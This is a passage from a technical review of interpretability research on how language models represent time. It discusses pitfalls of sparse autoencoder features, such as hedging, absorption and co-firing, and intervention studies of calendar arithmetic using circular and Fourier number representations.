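The calculation above doesn't apply to SAEs that limit the number of active features instead of penalising total activation, but these can still mix variables. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that an SAE with fewer features than variables mixes correlated variables. They trace this to the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty.

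A small calculation shows how the error alone can cause mixing. Suppose the dictionary has a "three" feature but no room for an "ago" feature, and "ago" accompanies "three" 60% of the time. If the "three" feature also adds an amount $c$ of the "ago" direction whenever it fires, the average squared error in that direction is

$$0.6\,(1-c)^2 + 0.4\,c^2$$

The error is 0.6 when $c$ = 0 and reaches its minimum of 0.24 when $c$ = 0.6. The best available "three" feature is therefore partly an "ago" feature.

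An SAE with enough features has the same problem if too few of them can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from five variables, of which two were active on average. One variable tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE limited to an average of two active features recovered all five variables exactly. When they started another SAE at this solution but limited it to an average of 1.8 active features, training moved it away, and its features for the other four variables each picked up some of the first. When the first variable tended to be absent when the others were present, their features picked up a negative amount of it instead.

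In a larger test with 50 variables, 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to 5 active features got every feature wrong, while one that activated 18 still had many correct ones. The first SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true directions under the same limit. Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs at a given sparsity, so they would rate the wrong dictionary above the correct one.

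Nobody knows the correct number of active features for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how much feature directions overlap with ordinary activations. A feature for one rare variable should overlap little with most activations, whereas a feature that mixes several variables should overlap with many. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, their estimate was roughly 200 active features per token. Small probes built from the SAEs' features also did best at about that number, across more than 100 classification tasks. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features per token. The estimate of 200 is uncertain because neither measure identifies the model's variables. Raising the limit on active features can also cause dilution, as in Bhalla and colleagues' benchmark.

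For time expressions, this kind of mixing could make the numeric and relational components look entangled even if the model represents them separately. If a "three" feature also partly encodes "ago", suppressing it would disturb the relation as well as the number.

### When a general feature goes silent

Sometimes one variable implies another. If a token is "short", it also starts with S, so a model that represents both facts will always represent them together on that token. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A feature for "short" fires there instead. The "short" feature's direction overlaps only slightly with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, but it fires about five times as strongly as the general feature. It therefore adds about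 as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general feature normally would.

The researchers call this absorption. They tested it by asking the model for the first letter of words. For "short", suppressing the "short" feature had a far larger effect than suppressing any other feature. The effect disappeared when they first removed the feature's "starts with S" component. So the model still used the fact that "short" starts with S, but the SAE had moved this fact into the more specific "short" feature.

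They reproduced absorption with four variables in perpendicular directions. When the variables occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific variable occurred only alongside a more common, general one, the SAE learned a feature for their sum and switched off the general feature on those inputs. Activating one feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty, as with "three" and "ago". *Dictionary learning identifiability for understanding* gives a broader explanation. Two features form a stable pair only if each varies enough while the other is inactive, and the specific variable fails this condition because it never occurs without the general one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives absorption from the conditions for an optimal dictionary, without assuming that the data have true variables.

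Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general features don't activate at all and a single specific feature activates in their place. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and hedging is worse in narrower ones, so changing the dictionary size to reduce one error increases the other.

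"Ago" and "yesterday" both imply the past. A general "past" feature might therefore fail to fire on them, and a researcher could wrongly infer that the model treats them differently from "before now". This doesn't always happen, since the largest GPT-2 dictionary described earlier has three features that fire on every weekday name alongside its single-day features. The absorption study measured only first letters, so nobody knows how common the problem is among time features. Because absorption can leave only one feature firing when two properties are present, a lack of co-firing is weak evidence that a model treats the properties as unrelated.

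### How a sentence template imitates composition

The opposite error starts with two features that do match separate variables. A researcher sees them fire together and concludes that the model combines them. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 sentences are police reports with wording like "Police arrested three men a week ago". A number feature and an "ago" feature may each be active on a sentence's last token.

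| Invented data | Sentences | Number feature active | "Ago" feature active | Both active | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Other sentences | 9,000 | 900 | 180 | 18 | 18 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,700 | 680 | 418 | 116 |

Within each kind of sentence, the features are independent. In police reports, for example, the number feature is active 80% of the time whether or not the "ago" feature is. But over all sentences, they fire together 3.6 times as often as expected by chance, because police reports often contain both a number and a date. The number in the example sentence counts men and isn't part of the time expression.

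A model that does combine "three" with "ago" to work out a date could produce the same totals. To find out whether a model combines them, an experimenter has to change one of the features and check whether the date changes accordingly.

### Features that correlate with a counter but don't control it

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of test to small transformers trained on artificial languages. The rules of such a language are known, so the researchers could check features against the quantities the rules depend on. One language consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, such as "plus 3 5". To finish an expression correctly, the model must track how many more parts are needed.

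An SAE on the output of the model's first layer had a feature that was active exactly when one more part was needed to complete an expression, so it looks like part of a counter. The researchers fixed the feature at its largest value, at zero and at the negative of its largest value, then let the model complete unfinished expressions. In the four examples they show, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more parts, the model added the correct number whatever the value of the feature.

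A second model had learned a simple fragment of English, and its SAE had a feature that fired only on adjectives. The researchers fixed this feature at a range of values while the model wrote sentences. The proportions of nouns, verbs and adjectives hardly changed, and neither did the share of grammatical sentences.

These models write valid strings more than 99% of the time, so the arithmetic model must track the missing parts somehow. The feature might be a by-product of that process, or several features might carry the count, so that changing one leaves enough information in the others. In either case, the feature correlated almost perfectly with a number but could not be used to change it. Menon and colleagues suggest adding a term to SAE training that rewards features for affecting the output, and report early success with it on the same artificial languages.

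### Clusters of co-firing features in real dictionaries

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for features that fire together in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They compared how often features $i$ and $j$ are active on the same token with the product of their separate rates, $p(i)\,p(j)$, which is the rate expected if the features fire independently. Many pairs fired together less often than this, and some more often. The excess co-firing shrank as the dictionaries got larger.

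To find clusters, they scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is:

$$J(i,j) = \frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i \cup A_j|}$$

They then removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 features. In the invented data, a feature active on every sentence would fire with the "ago" feature 680 times, more often than the number feature does. But its Jaccard similarity with the "ago" feature would be 0.07, compared with 0.21 for the number feature. Jaccard similarity therefore stops very common features from linking to everything. Neither it nor the comparison with $p(i)\,p(j)$ removes the effect of the police reports.

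One cluster in the first layer of GPT-2 has eight features related to weekdays. Seven each respond to a different day, and their activations form a ring in calendar order. The eighth looks like a second "Tuesday" feature on its own, but within the cluster it fires alongside the feature for whichever day is named when the name has no space before it. The two features combine, but one represents the day and the other a detail of typing. A similar cluster for months lacks May, whose feature fires in isolation. May also differed from the other months in word vectors.

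Two other clusters concern numbers and quantities. One in Gemma-2-2B fires on the words "two" to "ten", but not on "one" or on digits, and two of its features vary in strength with the size of the number. When Clarke and colleagues trained a probe for number words, the feature closest to the probe's direction was the "one" feature, which was left out of the cluster because it rarely fires with the others. They suspect absorption. The other cluster fires on "of" in phrases such as "some of" and "all of". Its "some of" feature is stronger than its "all of" feature in "many of", but weaker in "almost all of".

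Clarke and colleagues distinguish these compositional clusters from ones that reflect ambiguity. Their main example of ambiguity is "how", which can introduce a question, a manner or a degree. If the context leaves the sense open, features for several senses are partly active. These features are alternatives, so it would be a mistake to read them as components. Similarly, "I'll do it in three days" can mean after three days or within three days, and a model might activate a feature for each reading.

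Even a compositional cluster may reflect the SAE more than the model. Clarke and colleagues point out that a small dictionary may have a "red" feature and a "circle" feature simply because it has no room for "red circle". Their results give this worry some support. In an SAE with about 22 active features per token instead of about 80, the "of" cluster had more distinct categories and looked less compositional. They also picked the clusters by eye and didn't test them with interventions. None of the clusters they describe in detail combines a number with "before", "after" or "ago".

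### Taking the other features into account

If the dictionary contained a feature for police reports, we could check whether the number feature still helps predict the "ago" feature once we know whether the police-report feature is active. In the invented data, the "ago" feature is active on 24.6% of sentences with a number and 3.2% of those without, a difference of 21 percentage points. The difference is zero when we look only at police reports or only at the other sentences.

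*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) applies this idea to whole dictionaries, using public SAEs for Google's Gemma models. It builds a graph in which two features have a link only if one helps to predict the other after taking other features into account. The Ising method described earlier has the same aim. The new method uses a procedure called nodewise LASSO, which predicts the activation of feature $i$ on each token $t$ from the other features:

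$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_t \Big(f_i(t) - \sum_{j \ne i}\beta_{ij}\,f_j(t)\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_{j \ne i} |\beta_{ij}|$$

The second term pushes most of the weights $\beta_{ij}$ to exactly zero. The features whose weights survive become the neighbours of feature $i$.

*Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* describes a similar method in more detail, applied to a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 27B. For each feature, the method first selects candidate neighbours whose activations correlate with that feature's. It then runs the LASSO and keeps a link between two features only if each is selected as a predictor of the other. The author repeated this on 30 random samples of text, each time also running a null version in which every feature's activations were shuffled separately to destroy any real association.

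| Link appears in at least | Links found | Links expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| 2 samples | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 3 samples | 31,429 | 110 |
| 10 samples | 5,286 | 0 |
| 30 samples | 302 | 0 |

Chance would produce about 96% of the links found in a single pass. Requiring a link to appear in two samples reduces this share to about 3.5%. Co-firing results from one small sample without a null comparison could therefore be mostly noise.

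Shuffling and resampling guard only against links that arise by chance in the sample. Police reports would be common in every sample, so the link they cause would survive resampling and look highly significant against shuffled data. Only the LASSO step can remove it, and only if the dictionary has a feature for police reports that passes the first selection. Conditioning on other features can also create false links. If a merged "three … ago" feature fires exactly when both variables are present, then "three" and "ago" never occur together among the tokens where it does not fire, so they would appear to exclude each other even if they were independent overall.

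The statistical theory behind the method also fits SAEs imperfectly. When variables have a joint normal distribution, a missing link between two of them means they have no linear relation given all the others, as *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) explains. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006) proves that the LASSO procedure recovers the correct graph in this setting as the data grow. SAE feature activations are far from normal, since in the Gemma dictionary they are zero about 99.9% of the time. The write-up of the preliminary results acknowledges this and adds that a stable link does not show that the features are faithful to the model.

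The 302 most stable links connect 227 features. After removing tiny groups that mostly contained duplicates, the author found small groups for possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", and relative clauses such as "which" followed by a verb. One group of five features responds to "has been", alone or with particular words after it. "Has been" describes a state or event that came before the present or continues up to it, so this group is the closest in the graph to the relational component of time, though it may equally represent a common pair of words. Another group, from a larger and less tidy part of the graph, responds to "2" as a prefix in various contexts. No reported group combines a number with a temporal relation.

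### Using co-firing to choose what to test

Co-firing is still useful for finding groups to test. A dictionary of 131,000 features has about 8.6 billion pairs, far too many to test by intervention. Only 57,047 links appeared in at least two samples. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) defends correlations on similar grounds. Causal methods trace which features affect each other on one prompt, while correlations take less computation and can map a whole dictionary's features across many texts.

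Analyzing co-firing also reveals details that other inspections miss, such as the spelling role of the eighth weekday feature. Neither similarity between feature directions nor raw correlations between activations explain the 2026 graphs well, so the graphs contain information that these simpler comparisons lack.

To look for the missing relational features, a researcher could start from known number features and list the features that remain linked to them after conditioning. The texts should include numbers without relations ("three men"), relations without numbers ("before lunch") and the same number with opposite relations ("three days before" and "three days after"). This variety would reduce the effect of fixed templates and make the SAE less likely to merge numbers and relations into single features. The researcher could then test whether changing one of the listed features reverses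 the direction in which "three" moves the answer.

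## Whether models calculate with the calendar circle or with numbers

A language model could answer "What month is six months after August?" in two natural ways. It could move halfway round the circle of months, or it could turn August into 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 back into February. Both methods give February, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. To find out, two research groups changed activations in the middle of such calculations, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

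### Moving a weekday around the circle

Engels and colleagues found circles of weekdays and months in SAE dictionaries, then tested whether models use them. Their prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", cover every weekday with offsets of 1 to 7 days and every month with offsets of 1 to 12 months. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored highest among the seven days or twelve months.

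| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 did about as well as guessing on calendar arithmetic, although its activations contain clear circles for both weekdays and months. A model can therefore have these circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

Engels and colleagues intervened on the other two models, at the token that names the starting day or month. They reduced the activation there to its five largest principal components (matrix $W$) and trained a linear probe $P$ to turn these into a point on a circle. The target for day $\alpha$, written $\text{circle}(\alpha)$, is its place among seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. To replace the starting day with another day $\alpha'$, they built the new activation

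$$\mathbf{x}^* = \bar{\mathbf{x}} + W^\top P^{+}\big(\text{circle}(\alpha') - PW\bar{\mathbf{x}}\big)$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation over all prompts and $P^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $P$, which maps points on the plane back to the five components. The new activation has the chosen position on the circle and average values everywhere else. This removes any other trace of the original day that might undo the change. If later layers read the day from the circle, moving Monday to Friday in "Two days from Monday is" should change the answer from Wednesday to Sunday.

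They measured the effect by the logit difference, which is the original answer's logit minus the new answer's. A logit is the score a model gives to a candidate token, so a negative difference means the new answer scores higher. For comparison, they replaced the whole activation with the activation from a prompt about the other day, replaced only its five principal components, or replaced everything with the average. In early layers, moving the point on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than replacing the five components, but that comparison is uneven because the five-component swap left the rest of the original activation in place. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

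In one version of the experiment, Engels and colleagues took the plane of the weekday cluster from their layer 8 SAE for Mistral and fitted the circle within it. Intervening on this plane gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, while the directly fitted circle gave 0.03. The weekday features, as a group, therefore identified a plane that the model uses across neighbouring layers. The experiment did not test any single weekday feature.

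Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks". But their interventions show only that the plane contains enough information to identify the starting day and that later layers use this information. Any method of calculation must first identify the starting day, so a model that turns Friday into a number and adds 2 would respond to the interventions in the same way as a model that moves two places round the circle.

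They also moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle and recorded the top answer for each point. The answer depended mainly on the angle. This result fits both a model that rotates the point and one that divides the plane into seven sectors and looks up the day for each.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found evidence for sectors in Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of Llama 3 8B. When they moved the layer 2 activation at a weekday token around the ring at constant speed, the model's output changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between. They also measured how much small changes in layer 2 affect layer 28, and found seven zones of low sensitivity, one for each day, that extend from the centre like spokes. Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL showed a similar pattern.

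Gupta and colleagues also re-examined the claim by Engels and colleagues that "very late on Monday" lies partway towards Tuesday. Clock times shifted weekday activations in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted them by similar amounts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation along the ring hardly changed the model's predicted hour. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the ring's plane, derived from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. These results weaken the case for treating a "Tuesday" feature as one section of a continuous weekday variable, because that case relied on positions between the days being meaningful.

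### Finding the starting month and the offset

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the calculation further in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, also using Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model about months ("What month is six months after August?"), weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and also gave it plain sums such as "6+8=".

Their main method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a subspace by training instead of choosing it from principal components. The researcher specifies which variables the answer should depend on, here the starting month and the offset, then tests a subspace with interchange interventions, which copy its contents from one prompt into another. Copying from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December if the subspace holds the starting month, or to October if it holds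 the offset.

For an original activation $\mathbf{h}_o$ and a second activation $\mathbf{h}_c$, the copy is

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_o + R\,(R^\top\mathbf{h}_c - R^\top\mathbf{h}_o)$$

The $k$ columns of $R$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. DAS adjusts $R$ to make the predicted answers as likely as possible, without changing the language model. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of copies that produce the predicted answer.

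Feucht and colleagues trained a separate subspace for each task and variable at the last token of the prompt. Each subspace had up to 16 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in the full residual stream. The results changed abruptly at the MLP of layer 18.

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
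| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The paper's main text reports accuracy above 95% on the calendar tasks before the MLP, which is slightly too high for the starting month and hour. Immediately after the MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, so the MLP seems to combine the starting month and the offset into a result. Swapping whole activations indicated that the offset reaches the last token first, at about layer 15, and the starting month arrives by about layer 18.

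These accuracies come from 512 pairs of prompts that were not used to train DAS, but most of the individual prompts also appeared in training pairs. DAS used only prompts that the model answers correctly, which left about 70 for weekdays. The 3,584 training pairs would have included nearly all of them, so the table is better evidence about these prompts than about other wordings.

### Reading the sum as a number

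If the MLP in layer 18 produces the number 14 for "six months after August", copying its result into a plain sum should make the model output 14. Feucht and colleagues tested this by combining the answer subspaces for month arithmetic and plain addition, then swapping the activation within the combined subspace. Neither subspace had been trained to make a month prompt produce a number.

The copy made the model output the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting cases where it output 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra 100 appears because calendar sums never need a hundreds digit, so the month prompt may leave it unspecified. The copy never made the model output a month.

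The copy also produced different numbers for sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15, which both mean March. These sums are the same point on a circle of months, so the activation at layer 18 must contain more than a position on that circle. This is stronger evidence against pure rotation than the failure to find a circle there, because it doesn't depend on the method used to search for circles.

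Copying in the opposite direction also worked. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into a month prompt, the model tended to answer "February". At the best layers, copying succeeded at least 40% of the time for all three calendar tasks. For months, the success rate was similar to the model's normal accuracy, so later layers seem able to convert a sum from plain addition into a month.

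Many wrong answers arise during this conversion. For example, "twenty months after October" gives 10 + 20 = 30, which must then be converted to June. For 63% of the month prompts that the model got wrong, copying the result into a plain sum still gave the correct total. Accuracy on months fell as the sum increased, from 100% for sums up to 12 to 68% for 13 to 24 and 31% above that. If the model moved round a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January.

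However, this difficulty with passing December depends on the setup. For offsets of up to 12 months, 78 combinations of starting month and offset pass the end of the year. Llama-3.1-8B answered about two thirds of them correctly in the format used by Feucht and colleagues, whereas Llama 3 8B answered 77 correctly in the experiment by Engels and colleagues. The experiments differed in wording, model version and scoring, as Engels and colleagues compared only the model's scores for the twelve months. The errors alone are therefore weak evidence about how the models calculate.

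Weekdays fit the numerical account less well because it is unclear which number stands for which day. With Monday as 1, the numbers obtained from weekday prompts were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. Using this shift, Feucht and colleagues could predict reasonably well the results of copying from plain sums into weekday prompts. But a later experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers weekdays.

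### Numbers as positions on several circles

The number 14 at layer 18 is itself made of circles, but their periods come from the decimal system and not from the calendar. A circle of period $T$ represents a number $n$ by the point

$$\big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\big)$$

so numbers that differ by $T$ have the same position. Researchers call these coordinates Fourier features. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found such features with periods 2, 5 and 10 and showed by ablation that they matter for addition. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found a circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Moving a digit five places round its circle often changed the number as expected.

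Feucht and colleagues trained probes to read these coordinates from activations for plain sums, then applied the probes to the calendar tasks and found the same circles. The angles below show how several circles together identify a sum.

| Sum | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 72° | April |
| 13 | 180° | 216° | 108° | 234° | January |
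| 14 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 252° | February |

The shorter circles place neighbouring numbers such as 13 and 14 far apart, but they cannot distinguish 4 from 14. That requires a circle with a longer period, such as 20.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain account by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, explains that the model adds separately on each circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 8 and 6. On the circle of period 5, it adds 3 (8 mod 5) and 1 (6 mod 5) to get 4. On the circle of period 10, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, which has the same position as 4.

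Adding angles requires multiplication, as the standard formula shows:

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$$

The neurons in Llama's MLPs can compute such products, because each one takes two weighted sums of the activation, called gate and up, passes the gate through a smooth function, and multiplies the result by up. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output lies largely within the answer subspace for plain sums. Using a cut-off chosen by eye, they found 28, about 0.2% of that MLP's neurons. Of these, 16 also met the criterion for months and 15 for weekdays.

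The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each group writes to the circle of the same period. One neuron with period 10 responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. The sums are 13, 13 and 33, which all end in 3.

Ablations show that the neurons matter. The calendar figures below are for offsets of up to one cycle.

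| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in the MLP set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

So the 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to the tasks. Accuracy without them is still well above guessing, so other parts of the model must help or compensate. Setting only the two neurons with period 2 to zero moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, as expected if the period-2 circle separates odd sums from even ones.

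The evidence from steering is weaker. Feucht and colleagues moved the Fourier features in a calendar prompt to the positions for a different sum. For example, "four months after March" has the sum 7, and changing it to 6 should produce June instead of July. This worked on average, but only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their normal size. It succeeded for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Activations so far outside their normal range might also affect the model in ways that normal activations do not. The copying experiments avoid this problem because they use values from real prompts.

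For weekdays, the steering used only periods of 2, 5 and 10. These are enough to distinguish the targets 0 to 6, but sums of 4 and 14 have the same positions on all three circles even though they lead to different weekdays. Since the model gets most weekday questions right, it must also use other information to distinguish such sums.

### How far the two accounts conflict

The two results mostly don't contradict each other, because the two groups intervened at different points in the model. Engels and colleagues changed the token that names the starting day, before the model had copied the day elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues studied the last token at layer 18, where the model combines the day with the offset. Both results can hold if the model reads the starting day or month from a calendar circle, calculates with numbers, and converts the sum back to the circle.

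Feucht and colleagues found circles where this account predicts them. The circle for the starting day or month was present at the token for that day or month through most layers. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the sum had appeared. Engels and colleagues had also found a circle for the answer at the last token in layer 25 of Mistral.

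It is less certain that layer 18 has no answer circle than that later layers have one. Feucht and colleagues searched only the five largest principal components. Engels and colleagues also saw no clear answer circle in the largest components, and found one only after subtracting everything they could predict from the starting day and the offset separately. The search at layer 18 might therefore have missed a small circle. Even so, a calendar circle could not explain why 3 and 15 give different numbers.

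One disagreement remains about how models calculate the answer. Engels and colleagues suggested that models may use trigonometry on the seven-day circle, as small networks trained on modular addition do. Those networks use a "clock" algorithm that combines sines and cosines as in the formula above. Feucht and colleagues found a similar combination of angles, but with decimal periods. Researchers disagree about the mechanism even for ordinary addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) cites a rival account in which models have no single algorithm and rely on many heuristics, each implemented by specific neurons.

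Experiments near the output support the idea that models use the circle to represent answers. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that distances along fitted curves for weekdays and months correlate strongly with distances between the corresponding output distributions. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 28 instead of layer 2, the output changed more smoothly. Late in the network, a position between two days may simply mean that the model divides probability between them.

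The numerical account is well supported for months and hours in Llama-3.1-8B but less complete for weekdays. Nobody has yet repeated the copying experiments on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, the models in which Engels and colleagues changed the calendar circle. Both models contain decimal digit circles that would suit the numerical method, but they may not use them for calendar questions. It is also unknown how Llama-3.1-8B turns 14 into February. The model performs poorly on explicit questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", so it probably doesn't apply a general rule for remainders.

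### Quantity, anchor and direction

These experiments give the clearest causal evidence so far that a model can separate a quantity from its anchor. Changing either the offset or the starting month before the layer 18 MLP, while keeping the other fixed, usually changes the answer as predicted. This is evidence of separate effects, as defined earlier, but it doesn't show that the two subspaces are perpendicular or that any SAE has separate features for the offset and the starting month.

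The anchor and the offset stop being separate in these neurons. When the task involves hours, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly the anchor through one set of weights and mainly the offset through the other, by the researchers' criterion. In one neuron of period 5, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the up reading responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. Multiplying the two readings combines the anchor and the offset into their sum. An SAE trained on the last token's activations at layer 17 could therefore find offset features that are much harder to find at layer 19, where the sum has largely replaced the offset.

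This separation doesn't seem necessary for addition. In plain sums, copying either number alone worked only 62% to 64% of the time, even though the same neurons carry out the addition. A calendar question has a month name and a number word, which are easily distinguished, whereas "6+8=" has two numbers with interchangeable roles. Part of the separation in calendar questions may therefore come from the kind of word rather than from the roles of quantity and anchor.

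The prompts in both studies use "from", "after" and "in", and the answer is always a later time. Feucht and colleagues explicitly exclude backward questions such as "what month is 4 months before July?", and their additional prompt templates include none. Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 50% on questions of the form "In three days, what day will it be?", which suggests that the same neurons serve different expressions of a forward shift. But without prompts that use "before", one can't tell whether the offset subspace holds the quantity 6 or the instruction +6, because the sign $s$ in the formula anchor + $s \cdot n$ is always positive, which makes $n$ and $s \cdot n$ the same.

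The model could answer that question in at least two ways. It could subtract 4 from 7 to get 3, or add 8 (12 − 4) to get 15. Both give March, but copying the result into a plain sum should give 3 if the model subtracted and 15 if it added. Subtraction would also have a simple form on the circles of Fourier features. Changing an offset from $+n$ to $-n$ reverses the sign of its sine and leaves its cosine the same, so "before" could act on only the sine half of the offset's coordinates.

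Research on ordinary subtraction gives some reason to expect that a model can get the quantity right and the direction wrong. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found that open models are consistently worse at subtraction than at addition. When the answer should be negative, they often give the right number without the minus sign, even though probes can read from the activations that a minus sign is needed. The same error would be recognisable in a calendar question. Five months before February is 2 − 5 = −3, or September, but dropping the minus sign gives 3, or March. However, the sign of an answer doesn't always match the direction in the question, since 5 − 2 also counts backwards but has a positive answer.

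Some tests of temporal reasoning vary the direction. *TimeBench* (2023) includes questions about dates both before and after a given month, and *PRIMETIME* (2025) has tasks that add or subtract days. Both tests measure only the models' answers. No published intervention study appears to compare "before" with "after" in calendar arithmetic while keeping the anchor and the number fixed.

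## What happens when sparse time features are removed or amplified

The calendar experiments changed subspaces that researchers had fitted to a chosen variable, so they don't show whether changing a dictionary's features would have the same effects. The most detailed experiments on the features themselves concern years. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) looked for transcoder features that help a model answer questions whose answers change over time. They asked each question in a dated form ("In 2024, who won the MTV Europe Music Award for Best Video?"), a relative form with "recently" in place of the date, and an undated form with neither.

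Govindan and colleagues took their features only from dated questions, which are mainly numeric, so their study mostly tests numeric questions rather than the mainly relational ones that use relative time.

### Scoring and sorting the features

They used questions about sport, politics and culture from 2020 to 2024 that the model answers with high confidence. For each one they built a graph whose nodes are active transcoder features and whose edges are the direct effects of features on each other and on the output logits. These effects are linear if the attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed, so one can add them up along every path. If the matrix $A$ holds the direct effects, $A^2$ holds the effects that pass through one other feature, $A^3$ those that pass through two, and so on:

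$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The influence score of feature $i$ weights its total effect on each possible next token $j$ by the probability $p_j$ that the model gives that token:

$$S_i = \sum_j p_j B_{ij}$$

Suppose a feature for "2020" has a direct effect of 0.2 on the correct answer's logit and an effect of 0.5 on another feature, whose effect on that logit is 0.4. The first feature's total effect on the logit is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and the first feature affects no other token's logit, that feature's score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

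A high score shows that a feature matters for the answer, but not that it has to do with time. Govindan and colleagues therefore kept only features that are active on the tokens of the year, then looked for features that the graphs have in common. If $N_i$ is the set of features in graph $i$, the features common to all graphs and those common to the graphs for year $y$ are

$$C_t = \bigcap_i N_i, \qquad C_y = \bigcap_{i:\ \text{year}(i)\,=\,y} N_i$$

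This gave them three categories, the last of which is a subset of the second.

| Category | Where it occurs | Examples of labels in Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Generic year features | every graph | "years starting with 20" |
| Single-year features | every graph for one year | features for 2020 or 2024 |
| Event features | every graph for one year, with a label about events or people | "coronavirus pandemic", "names of politicians and celebrities" |

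Gemma-2-2B has 31 generic features, most of them in layers 4 to 7, and about 40 features for each year. Event features appear as early as layer 4. Govindan and colleagues conclude that the model processes numbers and associated events in parallel rather than in separate stages.

### Suppressing the generic year features

To suppress or amplify a feature, they replaced its activation $n$ with

$$n' = m\,(a + n)$$

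Suppression in Gemma uses $a$ = 1 and $m$ = −2, so an activation of 3 becomes −8 and an activation of 0 becomes −2. Unlike ordinary ablation, this adds the opposite of the feature's direction at every token except the last two.

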